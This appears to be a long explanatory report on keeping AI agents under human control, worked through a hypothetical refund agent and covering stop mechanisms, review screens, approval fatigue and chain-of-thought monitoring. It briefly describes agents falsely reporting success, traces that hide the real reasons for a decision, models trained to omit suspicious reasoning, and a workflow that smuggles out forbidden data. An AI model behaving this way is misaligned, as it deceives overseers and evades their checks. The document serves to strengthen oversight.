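The steps can all appear to succeed and still not stop the agent's work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes its credential and sees the process end. But before the stop, the agent had reserved something at another service and left a message in a queue there. A program at that service can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. A refund that the shop's agent scheduled for the next morning could go out in the same way.

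Their remedy is a fence, a rule at each service that rejects any action relying on authority the overseer has withdrawn, even if the agent arranged it earlier. They tried this in a small test without real services. An already scheduled action took effect in all three runs where they only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority. In both runs where they added a fence, the service rejected the action. The test shows the mechanism can work, but a shop can use it only if its payment service and other suppliers support it.

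After a stop, the overseer should check whether anything is still happening. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the message "agent stopped" may show only that someone sent the command. Zhu and Wang allow three answers: everything under the old authority has stopped, something is known to be live, or the evidence is insufficient. They don't count insufficient evidence as success after a waiting period. If the payment service confirms the stop but the email service doesn't respond, the evidence is insufficient and the overseer should follow up, even if no new refunds appear in the ledger.

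Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. This may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both, so the shop and its vendor should agree beforehand who is responsible. The overseer should make the reversals from her own login. She has to use the ledger to choose which refunds to reverse, because reversing every refund from the past hour would take money from customers who were owed it.

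### How abruptly to stop

Engineers who build machines have to decide whether a stop should cut the power at once or let the machine slow down first. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which the robot manufacturer Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes for its users. The shop could have a version of each:

| Category | What happens to a machine | What could happen to the refund agent |
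|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately. | The payment service cancels its credentials immediately. |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. | It gets no new requests, the current one reaches a clean end, and then it loses its credentials. |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. | It pauses and keeps its credentials. |

Category 2 is convenient for short interruptions. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that keeping the power on lets a robot resume sooner and reduces wear. The robot may even restart by itself when its sensors detect that all workers have left the area. For the agent, this is a weakness, because anything that restarts it gives it access to the money again. The emergency-stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850, provides for categories 0 and 1.

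Category 1 suits most stops at the shop, because replacing a kettle takes several steps and it is better not to stop between them. But if the agent carries out the controlled stop itself, the stop again depends partly on its cooperation. It can still make sense to start this way, since the agent may know best which steps remain. The gateway should then enforce a time limit, such as 30 seconds, and revoke the agent's credentials when the time is up, whether or not the agent has finished. If money is going to the wrong people, the overseer should skip the wait and use category 0.

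Several of the rules in ISO 13850 would also suit a refund agent. A single human action must trigger the emergency stop, so the overseer should not have to log in to three services while refunds are going out. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. It must stay in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. If the shop, like many companies, runs software that automatically restarts any program that ends, that software could undo the stop within seconds unless it checks whether a stop is in force.

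ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without considering the consequences first. The stop's designers therefore have to consider them, including what happens to a customer whose request is half finished. The standard forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. One such safeguard is a limit of €200 per refund, enforced by the payment service, which works even when nobody is watching.

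A stop command may also fail to arrive. Some industrial robots avoid this problem by moving only while a worker holds a switch. OSHA describes a three-position switch that a worker inside the robot's area has to hold in the middle position, and the robot can't move if she lets go or squeezes too hard. For an agent, Zhu and Wang mention credentials that expire unless something keeps renewing them. If the shop's gateway had to renew the agent's login every five minutes, a broken connection to the gateway would end the agent's access rather than leave the agent running outside the overseer's control. However, every fault in the gateway would also stop the refunds.

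### Buying time with a hold

A shop that gets 1,000 requests a day receives one every 86 seconds on average, but an agent can work through a backlog much faster. Suppose it handles the overnight queue at one refund every 5 seconds, and a fault at 9:00:00 makes every refund after that wrong. The overseer takes 60 seconds to notice, 20 to decide and 15 to carry out the stop. In those 95 seconds, the agent sends

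95 / 5 = 19 wrong refunds.

Now suppose the payment service holds every refund for 120 seconds before paying it. The agent requests the first wrong refund at 9:00:05, so the customer would be paid at 9:02:05. The overseer's stop takes effect 30 seconds before that, at 9:01:35. None of the 19 refunds goes out, provided the stop cancels those on hold as well as blocking new ones.

If the agent acts every *i* seconds, the overseer needs *T* seconds to stop it, and the hold lasts *h* seconds, then about (*T* − *h*) / *i* wrong actions take effect, or none if *h* is longer than *T*. A hold therefore helps most when someone is watching closely:

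| Time to notice, decide and stop | Wrong refunds without a hold | Wrong refunds with a 120-second hold |
|---|---|---|
| 95 seconds | 19 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 36 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 696 |

At this pace, the hold can prevent at most 24 wrong refunds. It does almost nothing for an overseer who relies on a nightly program that compares the records. The shop could make the hold longer outside working hours, for example by holding all overnight refunds until someone arrives in the morning.

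The other option is to shorten the time to stop. A program at the payment service could stop all refunds when their total in any ten minutes exceeds a set amount. Sometimes a program can act before the harm occurs. *The Law of Stop* cites a study of agents that gradually drift towards breaking a rule, in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps in advance. At 5 seconds a step, that gives 15 to 20 seconds of warning, which is enough time for a program but not for a person who needs 95 seconds.

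*Law at the Speed of AI* reports a claim by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. A refund of the wrong amount would not trigger such a device, because sending refunds is within the agent's boundary.

Holding every action would slow the agent down for little benefit. An extra two minutes hardly matters for a refund, which the bank takes days to credit, but it can matter for a change of address if the parcel is about to leave. The overseer can reserve the hold for actions that are hard to reverse and that can wait, and let the agent look up orders or draft replies without delay. The hold also has to cover every way the agent can take such an action. If it applies only to card refunds, an agent that can issue gift vouchers could still pay customers immediately.

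### False stops and half-finished work

An unnecessary stop does the shop little harm. If the shop's 1,000 daily requests arrive evenly, it gets about 42 an hour, so a false alarm that stops the agent for half an hour delays about 21 customers. A fault that sends a wrong refund every 5 seconds could send 360 in the same half hour. The overseer should therefore stop the agent first and investigate afterwards, even if most of her stops turn out to be unnecessary. But if false alarms become frequent, somebody may turn off the automatic limit to get through a busy day.

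She can also use smaller stops, which are less disruptive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching the response to the seriousness of the anomaly, in steps that go from slowing the agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally ending it. If something looks odd but not alarming, the overseer could limit the agent to one refund a minute while she checks the ledger. Each added step is another option to consider under pressure, so she still needs the single button.

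Half-finished work is the more serious problem. Suppose the agent is replacing a broken kettle. It cancels the original order, and the stop takes effect before it creates the new one. The customer has no working kettle and no order for one, and the shop's records show only an ordinary cancellation. ISO/IEC defines an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. If the order database offered "replace item" as an atomic operation, a stop could take effect before or after the replacement but not partway through.

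This doesn't work across companies, because the shop can't make its payment service and its courier act as one system. For requests that involve both, the gateway can record a list of the planned steps before the first one starts. The agent may write the list, but the gateway should tick off each step when the reply arrives. After a stop, the list shows which customers are still waiting for something.

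For some systems, stopping is dangerous. An ISO/IEC specification defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A refund agent is close to a safe state whenever it is not transferring money. A self-driving car that loses power on a motorway is not in one, so its designers have to provide somewhere safe for it to stop. A system can also be safe while failing to do its job. The specification's example is a loan system that wrongly blocks an application without entering an unsafe state.

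### Handing the work to a person

Customers still need their refunds handled after the agent has stopped. ISO/IEC describes a transfer of control as one controller releasing a set of control points and another taking them over, possibly with a confirmation. The set has to be complete, because if the overseer takes over refunds while the agent still answers email, the agent may promise a customer €49 while the overseer is refusing the claim.

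She also takes over without having followed the work, like the plant operators Bainbridge described. Manheim and Homewood point out that some systems include a person only to "check a box" and were not built to support that person's judgement. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also warns against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". It reviewed research up to August 2026 and found better evidence that agents can act in new ways than that they can recover reliably when something goes wrong.

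The overseer can prepare by having a program build a list of open requests from the gateway's log, the payment ledger and the mail server's copies of the emails:

| What the records show | What she does |
|---|---|
| No refund request left the gateway. | Decides the case from the customer's email |
| The ledger shows the refund. | Tells the customer, if nobody has |
| A refund request left the gateway, but the ledger has no entry. | Asks the payment service before paying, so that the customer doesn't get the money twice |

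The agent's notes can help with the first group. It may have written, for instance, that it was waiting for a photograph of the kettle. She can use the notes to decide where to look, then check the email or ledger before she moves any money.

Even with a good list, she can't replace the agent. If a request takes her six minutes, she can handle ten an hour while 42 arrive. The shop would need more than four people working around the clock to keep up. She should therefore take over only the urgent cases, just as manual controls in a nuclear plant cover only critical functions. She can send everyone else an automatic message about the delay and look for the fault. Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade applies here, so she should process a few refunds by hand every week.

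Restarting the agent needs as much care as stopping it. ISO 13850 calls for someone to inspect a machine before resetting it after an emergency stop. At the shop, this means the overseer has to find the fault and check that no old copies of the agent are still running. New credentials help keep such copies out. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running agents in closed-off environments, issues new credentials at every restart and invalidates the old ones. The overseer also has to clear the queue at the payment service. If she froze the 19 wrong refunds without cancelling them, lifting the hold would send them.

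## Designing the screen on which a person checks the AI's work

The ledger, the gateway's log and the mail server's copies give the overseer records that the agent did not write. She still has to find the right evidence in them in the minute or two she can spend on a case, and the layout of her screen affects how easily she can do that. Many agents come with an action trace, a step-by-step account of their actions that often includes text the agent wrote.

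### What people miss in an action trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such traces. Most of the team works at Microsoft Research. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface shows the trace and the browser side by side. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

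In the opening study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the trace, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

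Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several mainly read the final answer, or looked further only when something seemed unlikely. That habit would work badly at the shop, because "€49 refunded" looks just as plausible when the refund hasn't gone through.

### The parts of a better screen

A screen for checking an agent's work can combine several tools:

| Tool | What it is for | Example at the shop |
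|---|---|---|
| Live view of the affected system | Seeing the current state without asking the agent | Today's refunds, read from the payment service |
| Before-and-after comparison | Seeing what an action changes | "Order 1187: 1 kettle → 3 kettles" |
| Claim beside evidence | Spotting a contradiction without searching for it | "€49 refunded" next to a ledger entry for €4.90 |
| Author label | Telling the agent's words from a record | "Written by the agent" beside the reason for a refund |
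| Sign that data are stale | Noticing that a figure has stopped updating | "Ledger last read at 14:02", in red after five minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | Comparing the result with what the customer needed, and seeing what the agent decided on its own | "Refund no higher than the price"; "assumed that the customer prefers money to a new kettle" |
| Overview with access to detail | Scanning many cases and opening a few | One line per case, with the customer's email one click away |
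| Approval prompt | Stopping an action before it takes effect | "Refund €147 for order 1187?" |

The pizza order shows why a live view is not enough. The participant could have checked the cart in the browser, but the trace already appeared to show what was in it. If the screen had put the trace's "three items added" directly above the cart's count of two, the contradiction would have been hard to miss.

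An overseer who watches the agent's browser sees only the pages the agent opens, not the affected system as a whole. If she is checking refunds, for example, her list should come from the payment service through her own login.

Before-and-after comparisons help because people often can't tell much about an action's effect from its name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a person who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a script called "setup.py" permits whatever the script contains. Similarly, a prompt that reads "Update order 1187" doesn't show what will change in the order.

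Each field needs its own author label, because a single ledger entry can combine an amount from the payment service with a reason written by the agent. The stale-data warning guards against silent failures like the one in the Ohio control room.

### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three ways of summarizing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text with citations explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. If the user wanted the price of a Friday train ticket, a requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. When the agent compared museum memberships, it assumed that the family would bring no guests.

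Participants saw finished answers and had to judge whether they were correct:

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list of requirements did best, but it also took the longest. The evidence is thin, since the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 good judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and some may have been easier.

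Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the plan, and an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price from a page. But people also felt lost without the steps. Those using the list went back to the full trace eight times, those using the flowchart four times, and those using the citations twice.

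The final design therefore linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the trace. It marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The results use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

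| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Accuracy for all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People who found an error found it faster, but accuracy rose only from 35 to 37 good judgements out of 48. Those who missed an error were more confident that the wrong answer was right. All these figures are uncertain because there were so few participants. The effect on confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing (0.01) to very large (1.88). Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

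The way the researchers made the summaries could explain some of the false confidence. They wrote them by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was false. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the screen showed a green tick. A clearer summary can therefore repeat an error and make it more convincing. One participant said that a tick makes the system look 100 percent confident.

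None of these studies tested ticks that came from independent records, so they don't show how well people would check the work with them. At the shop, a program can read the ledger and tick "refund no higher than the price" without relying on the agent's description of what it did. This should remove one source of false ticks.

### A screen for the refund agent

The overseer's main page could have a strip across the top with the total refunded today, the number of refunds on hold and the stop button. The two figures come from the payment service, and each shows when a program last read it. Below the strip is a list of the cases that need a decision, one line for each. A program sorts them by amount and by how soon the money will leave. When she opens the case of a broken kettle, she sees this:

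| Field | What she sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | "The kettle arrived broken. Please send me a new one." A photograph follows. | Mail server's copy |
| Payments | Paid €49, refunded €0 | Payment ledger, read at 14:02 |
| Proposed change | Refunded €0 → €49 | Request waiting at the gateway |
| Earlier changes to the order | None | Gateway log |
| Refund no higher than the price | Met | Program that reads the ledger |
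| Customer asked for a refund | Not checked | No source |
| Reason | "Item arrived damaged." | Written by the agent |
| Assumption | "The customer will accept money instead of a new kettle." | Written by the agent |
| Decision | Refund, replace, refuse or ask the customer | Overseer |

The amount is correct and the kettle may be broken, so a trace of this case would contain nothing suspicious. The problem appears in the customer's own words, which are at the top so that the overseer reads them before the agent's explanation.

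If the screen showed a green tick for everything except known failures, it would hide the most important item here, the one marked "Not checked", which the overseer has to check herself. The assumption the agent listed is useful too, but the agent may not list every choice it made, so she can't treat a missing assumption as proof that there was none.

The last row offers more than "approve" and "reject" because some of the Microsoft participants wanted to give the agent an alternative when it asked for permission. The row could also show how much time she has left to cancel a refund. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, suggests that prompts should show whether people can recover from an action.

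The overseer's approval should apply only to the action shown on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking the action's details from a recorder outside the agent and checking again if they change after the review. If the overseer approves a €49 refund and the agent then changes it to €94, the gateway should hold the new request until she has seen it.

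### Watching the agent as it works

Some products let a person follow the agent's browser and step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on web pages that manipulate their users, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent, so letting the video continue counted as approval and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

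Supervision helped against some kinds of manipulation. When the page had harmful default settings, 80 percent of supervisors avoided them, compared with 33 percent of people working alone. But when a page forced users to register, only 25 percent of supervisors avoided it, compared with 40 percent of people working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates they list show an improvement in only ten. Four stayed at 100 percent and two got worse. Each rate is based on only about 11 people, so the differences for single tasks mean little.

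Supervisors often avoided harm by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, without recognizing the manipulation. They tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. One participant said the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones". Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

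A live agent might have kept people more alert than a video, or overwhelmed them sooner. Either way, an overseer who follows the agent through order 1187 probably won't notice that the same customer has already received a refund under order 1178. A list of refunds by customer would show both.

Experienced users seem to do little live monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents to write software, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most did not regularly read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent and reviewed the finished code. The researchers think that small tasks made this possible, because the agent finished each one quickly.

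### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

The developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four:

| Shortcut | When it fails | Equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the plan instead of the work | The agent departs from the plan. | Approving "refund damaged items" without looking at the refunds |
| Treating code that passes its tests as correct | The tests don't cover the fault. | Accepting every refund that matches the ledger |
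| Skimming for anything odd | The error looks ordinary. | Scanning a column of amounts |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field | The reviewer can't recognize a mistake. | Accepting the agent's reading of another country's consumer law |

These are often reasonable ways to save time. Tests that a person has written and checked are evidence from outside the agent, much like the ledger. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

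Several developers found it harder to review code they had not written. One spent a long time just changing a font size. An agent asked to fix one thing might also alter others, so developers had to reread everything after each correction. A before-and-after comparison can reduce this work. When the shop's agent returns a corrected case, the screen should mark each field that has changed since the overseer last looked.

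Reviewers may also become less thorough over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to public software projects. The share of approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of people's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

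Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were probably not just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of how good the agents' code was. If it had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. We can't tell from the data how many bad changes they let through.

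### When approval becomes automatic

An approval prompt relies on a person's attention every time it appears. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

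A careful person would approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment in the same post gives better evidence of how carefully people check. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

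Anthropic published these figures to support a change that replaced most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage their own projects. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Even so, 13.6 percent is far too low for a shop to rely on. If the overseer did no better with 1,000 prompts a day, she would stop about 7 of the 50 wrong refunds.

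When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. This is only loosely comparable to how often they reject permission prompts, because people can reject a plan as a matter of taste, while a permission prompt usually concerns a routine step. Still, it suggests that people engage with a question when their answer can change the result.

People also avoid prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Such approvals may come from tired users, even if a vendor counts them as growing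 trust in its agent.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Most of an agent's steps need no correction, so the person gets used to making quick, intuitive judgements, which are poorly suited to the rare case that needs careful thought. Unused skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned. By the time a serious error appears, the overseer is less attentive and has less of the knowledge needed to catch it.

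The paper adds that the decline could affect the agent's training, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. That would make the next error harder to notice. The paper presents this as a possible mechanism and does not measure it in a deployed agent.

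The argument combines two claims, that people pay less attention as a session goes on and that they suffer a lasting loss of skill. The evidence for the loss of attention is fairly direct, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation, workers' own reports and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. Writing an essay differs from checking refunds, and Mitchell and colleagues call these findings initial evidence. They also draw on the interviews with developers, which are not a wholly separate source because Passi is an author of both papers.

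Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as a longer plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. But the code reviewers did adapt, by approving more and commenting less. Nobody measured how many errors they missed, so it is unclear whether this change was good or bad.

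The paper accepts that better explanations and logs are necessary but argues that they won't solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes attention that the overseer no longer has, and an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The confident mistakes in the Microsoft study support this. The paper therefore also asks employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and drop productivity targets that penalize careful checking. An overseer whose manager counts closed cases has a reason to click "approve" however well the screen is designed.

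The remaining objection is that developers will make agents so reliable that nobody needs to watch them. The reply is that this assumes progress that has not yet happened, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Training agents on human approval would not ensure that reliability if the people giving approval had stopped checking the work. Some recent models very rarely give misleading reports, which makes the objection stronger than the paper allows. But rare errors are also harder to recognize, because an overseer who sees one a month gets little practice.

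### What slower approval costs

One remedy is friction, a step that deliberately makes the overseer think before an action goes ahead. For example, the screen might display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" Mitchell and colleagues recommend friction, batch review and asking people to form their own view first, but they give no figures for the time these take. They also warn that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

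An experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some idea of the drawbacks of a more demanding prompt. It dealt with requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt suggests a problem. At the shop, a request to refund €147 for three kettles also looks correct if the agent has already changed the order from one kettle to three.

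Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
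| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most developed screen more than halved unsafe approvals and doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Linking the steps may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Taking longer was not enough by itself, because people spent the most time on the plain log.

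Checking 1,000 requests a day would take a person about four and a half hours with the short prompt and more than nine with the linked one. If the shop asked for approval only for the 40 largest refunds, the times would fall to 11 and 22 minutes. The shop could then use the linked prompt, which is the better of the two, provided that automatic checks cover the small refunds.

The shop will probably catch a smaller share of errors than these volunteers did. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, which probably kept them alert, while only 5 percent of the shop's are wrong. The volunteers also saw correct statements of each action's effect. In a separate test, the program that produces such statements detected 89.2 percent of violations, so a real screen would sometimes lack the warning. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with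 the linked version, the same as with the plain log.

In batch review, the overseer examines a group of related changes together, so one interruption replaces many. This helps the overseer catch errors that no single case reveals, such as two refunds to one customer for the same kettle. The main drawback is that customers wait longer. At the shop's average pace, a batch of 20 refunds takes about 29 minutes to fill, so the first customer waits that long before the review starts. One careless click can also release all 20. A program should assemble the batches so that the agent doesn't choose which cases appear together. The overseer should also be able to remove one refund without rejecting the rest.

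The most time-consuming remedy is for the overseer to decide a case before she sees the agent's proposal. This prevents the proposal from influencing her and leaves a record of how often she and the agent disagree, but she has to redo most of the agent's work. If checking a proposal takes two minutes and deciding a case from scratch takes six, 20 cases a day would take two hours instead of 40 minutes.

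She could do this for a few randomly chosen cases and for those that require judgement, such as whether a photograph really shows a broken kettle. These cases could also replace some of the refunds she processes by hand to maintain her skills. For the rest, the screen can hide the agent's proposal until she has opened the customer's email, which adds a few seconds to each case.

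## Using machine help when people cannot review everything

The overseer's screen helps her judge the cases that reach her. But if she has time to review only 50 of the shop's 1,000 requests a day, software will have to choose which 50 she sees. For cases that depend on what an email means, that software will probably be AI.

### The case for machine help

A person needs two minutes to check one refund. In that time, an agent working through a backlog at one refund every 5 seconds sends another 24. Hiring more reviewers helps only until the shop gives the agent more work. If people must review everything, their reading speed limits how much the agent can do, and the shop loses most of the benefit of using an agent.

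The overseer could not review some cases alone even with unlimited time. For example, a customer in Lisbon may write in Portuguese and cite a Portuguese consumer law. If the overseer knows neither the language nor the law, she needs a machine translation just to read the email. AI can also find problems that experts overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of research papers. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers made, 81.8 percent were correct.

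Raw records can be just as hard to understand. A ledger entry is clear enough, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, staff had thousands of events to interpret. A system that uses AI had raised the alarm.

People also miss defects in the work they do review. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for food and drink. Two people separately read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, but only 8 conversations were on both lists. In seven of the eight conversations that only one reader flagged, the other had missed a real defect.

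These are good arguments for machine help, and an overseer who rejected it would catch less. They don't show that the help should come from the agent itself, or from something that fails whenever the agent does. What matters about each aid is how much it shares with the overseen AI:

| Aid | What it reads | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Text that the agent's model wrote on the way to its answer | The author |
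| Activation probe | Numbers inside a model as it processes text | The agent's mistaken beliefs, if it reads the agent's own model |
| AI monitor | Whatever the shop gives it | The agent's account, if it reads nothing else, and perhaps the same weaknesses |
| Simple classifier | Words or sequences of actions | The agent's wording, if it reads the agent's messages |

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models write it mainly because doing so improves their performance. This is also why the trace can be informative, since if a model needs to write the text to solve a hard problem, some of its reasoning must be in the text.

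At the shop, a trace might contain the sentence "no confirmation from the payment service, but I will tell the customer it is done". The overseer would then know about the false success before the customer did. The ledger and the gateway record what the agent does, so they can't reveal a plan this early. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face if it had been running. Nobody can test that claim now, but it is plausible because the attack took several days and a great deal of planning.

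Davies and Bearman, whose report comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work:

1. The model writes a trace and needs it for complex reasoning.
2. The trace is in language that people can read.
3. It reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. A monitor that reads it detects harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the trace than with the agent's actions alone.

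The third condition is hard to check because a false trace can read as well as a true one. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can misrepresent the reasoning, and a test for each:

| What goes wrong | What could happen at the shop | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. | The agent pays because the email says "your colleague already approved this", but its trace cites the returns policy. | They add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the trace mentions it. |
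| The model needs to write the text, but the words don't describe what it is computing. | The trace discusses the photograph, which had no effect on the decision. | They alter the trace and see whether the answer changes as expected. |
| The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. | The trace looks routine. | They reword the trace without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse. |

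*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often rely on a cue, such as a leaked answer or a belief the user has stated, without mentioning it in the trace. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a benchmark in which traces revealed less when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the steps in between. Most of the shop's refunds are easy decisions for a current model, so the trace may contain few steps for a cue to shape and may therefore reveal less.

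A long trace doesn't guarantee that the task succeeded, either. In Advani's customer-service data, the model with the highest share of false successes averaged 1,274 characters per trace in those runs, compared with 486 for the other models.

Training can make traces less useful. If developers penalize a model for writing suspicious things in its trace, the model may learn to omit them without changing its behavior. Davies and Bearman list this as a threat to monitoring, along with designs that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

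OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new design called a looped transformer, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

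Outsiders can't easily follow the trend. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had between them reported on all five conditions, but no single company had. The companies also use different tests, so a shop can't use these figures to compare their models.

The shop may not see the trace anyway. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. Google shows the full text in its web console but not to programs that use its models. Developers have reason to withhold traces, since competitors could train their own models on them. But an overseer who sees only a summary can't tell what it leaves out.

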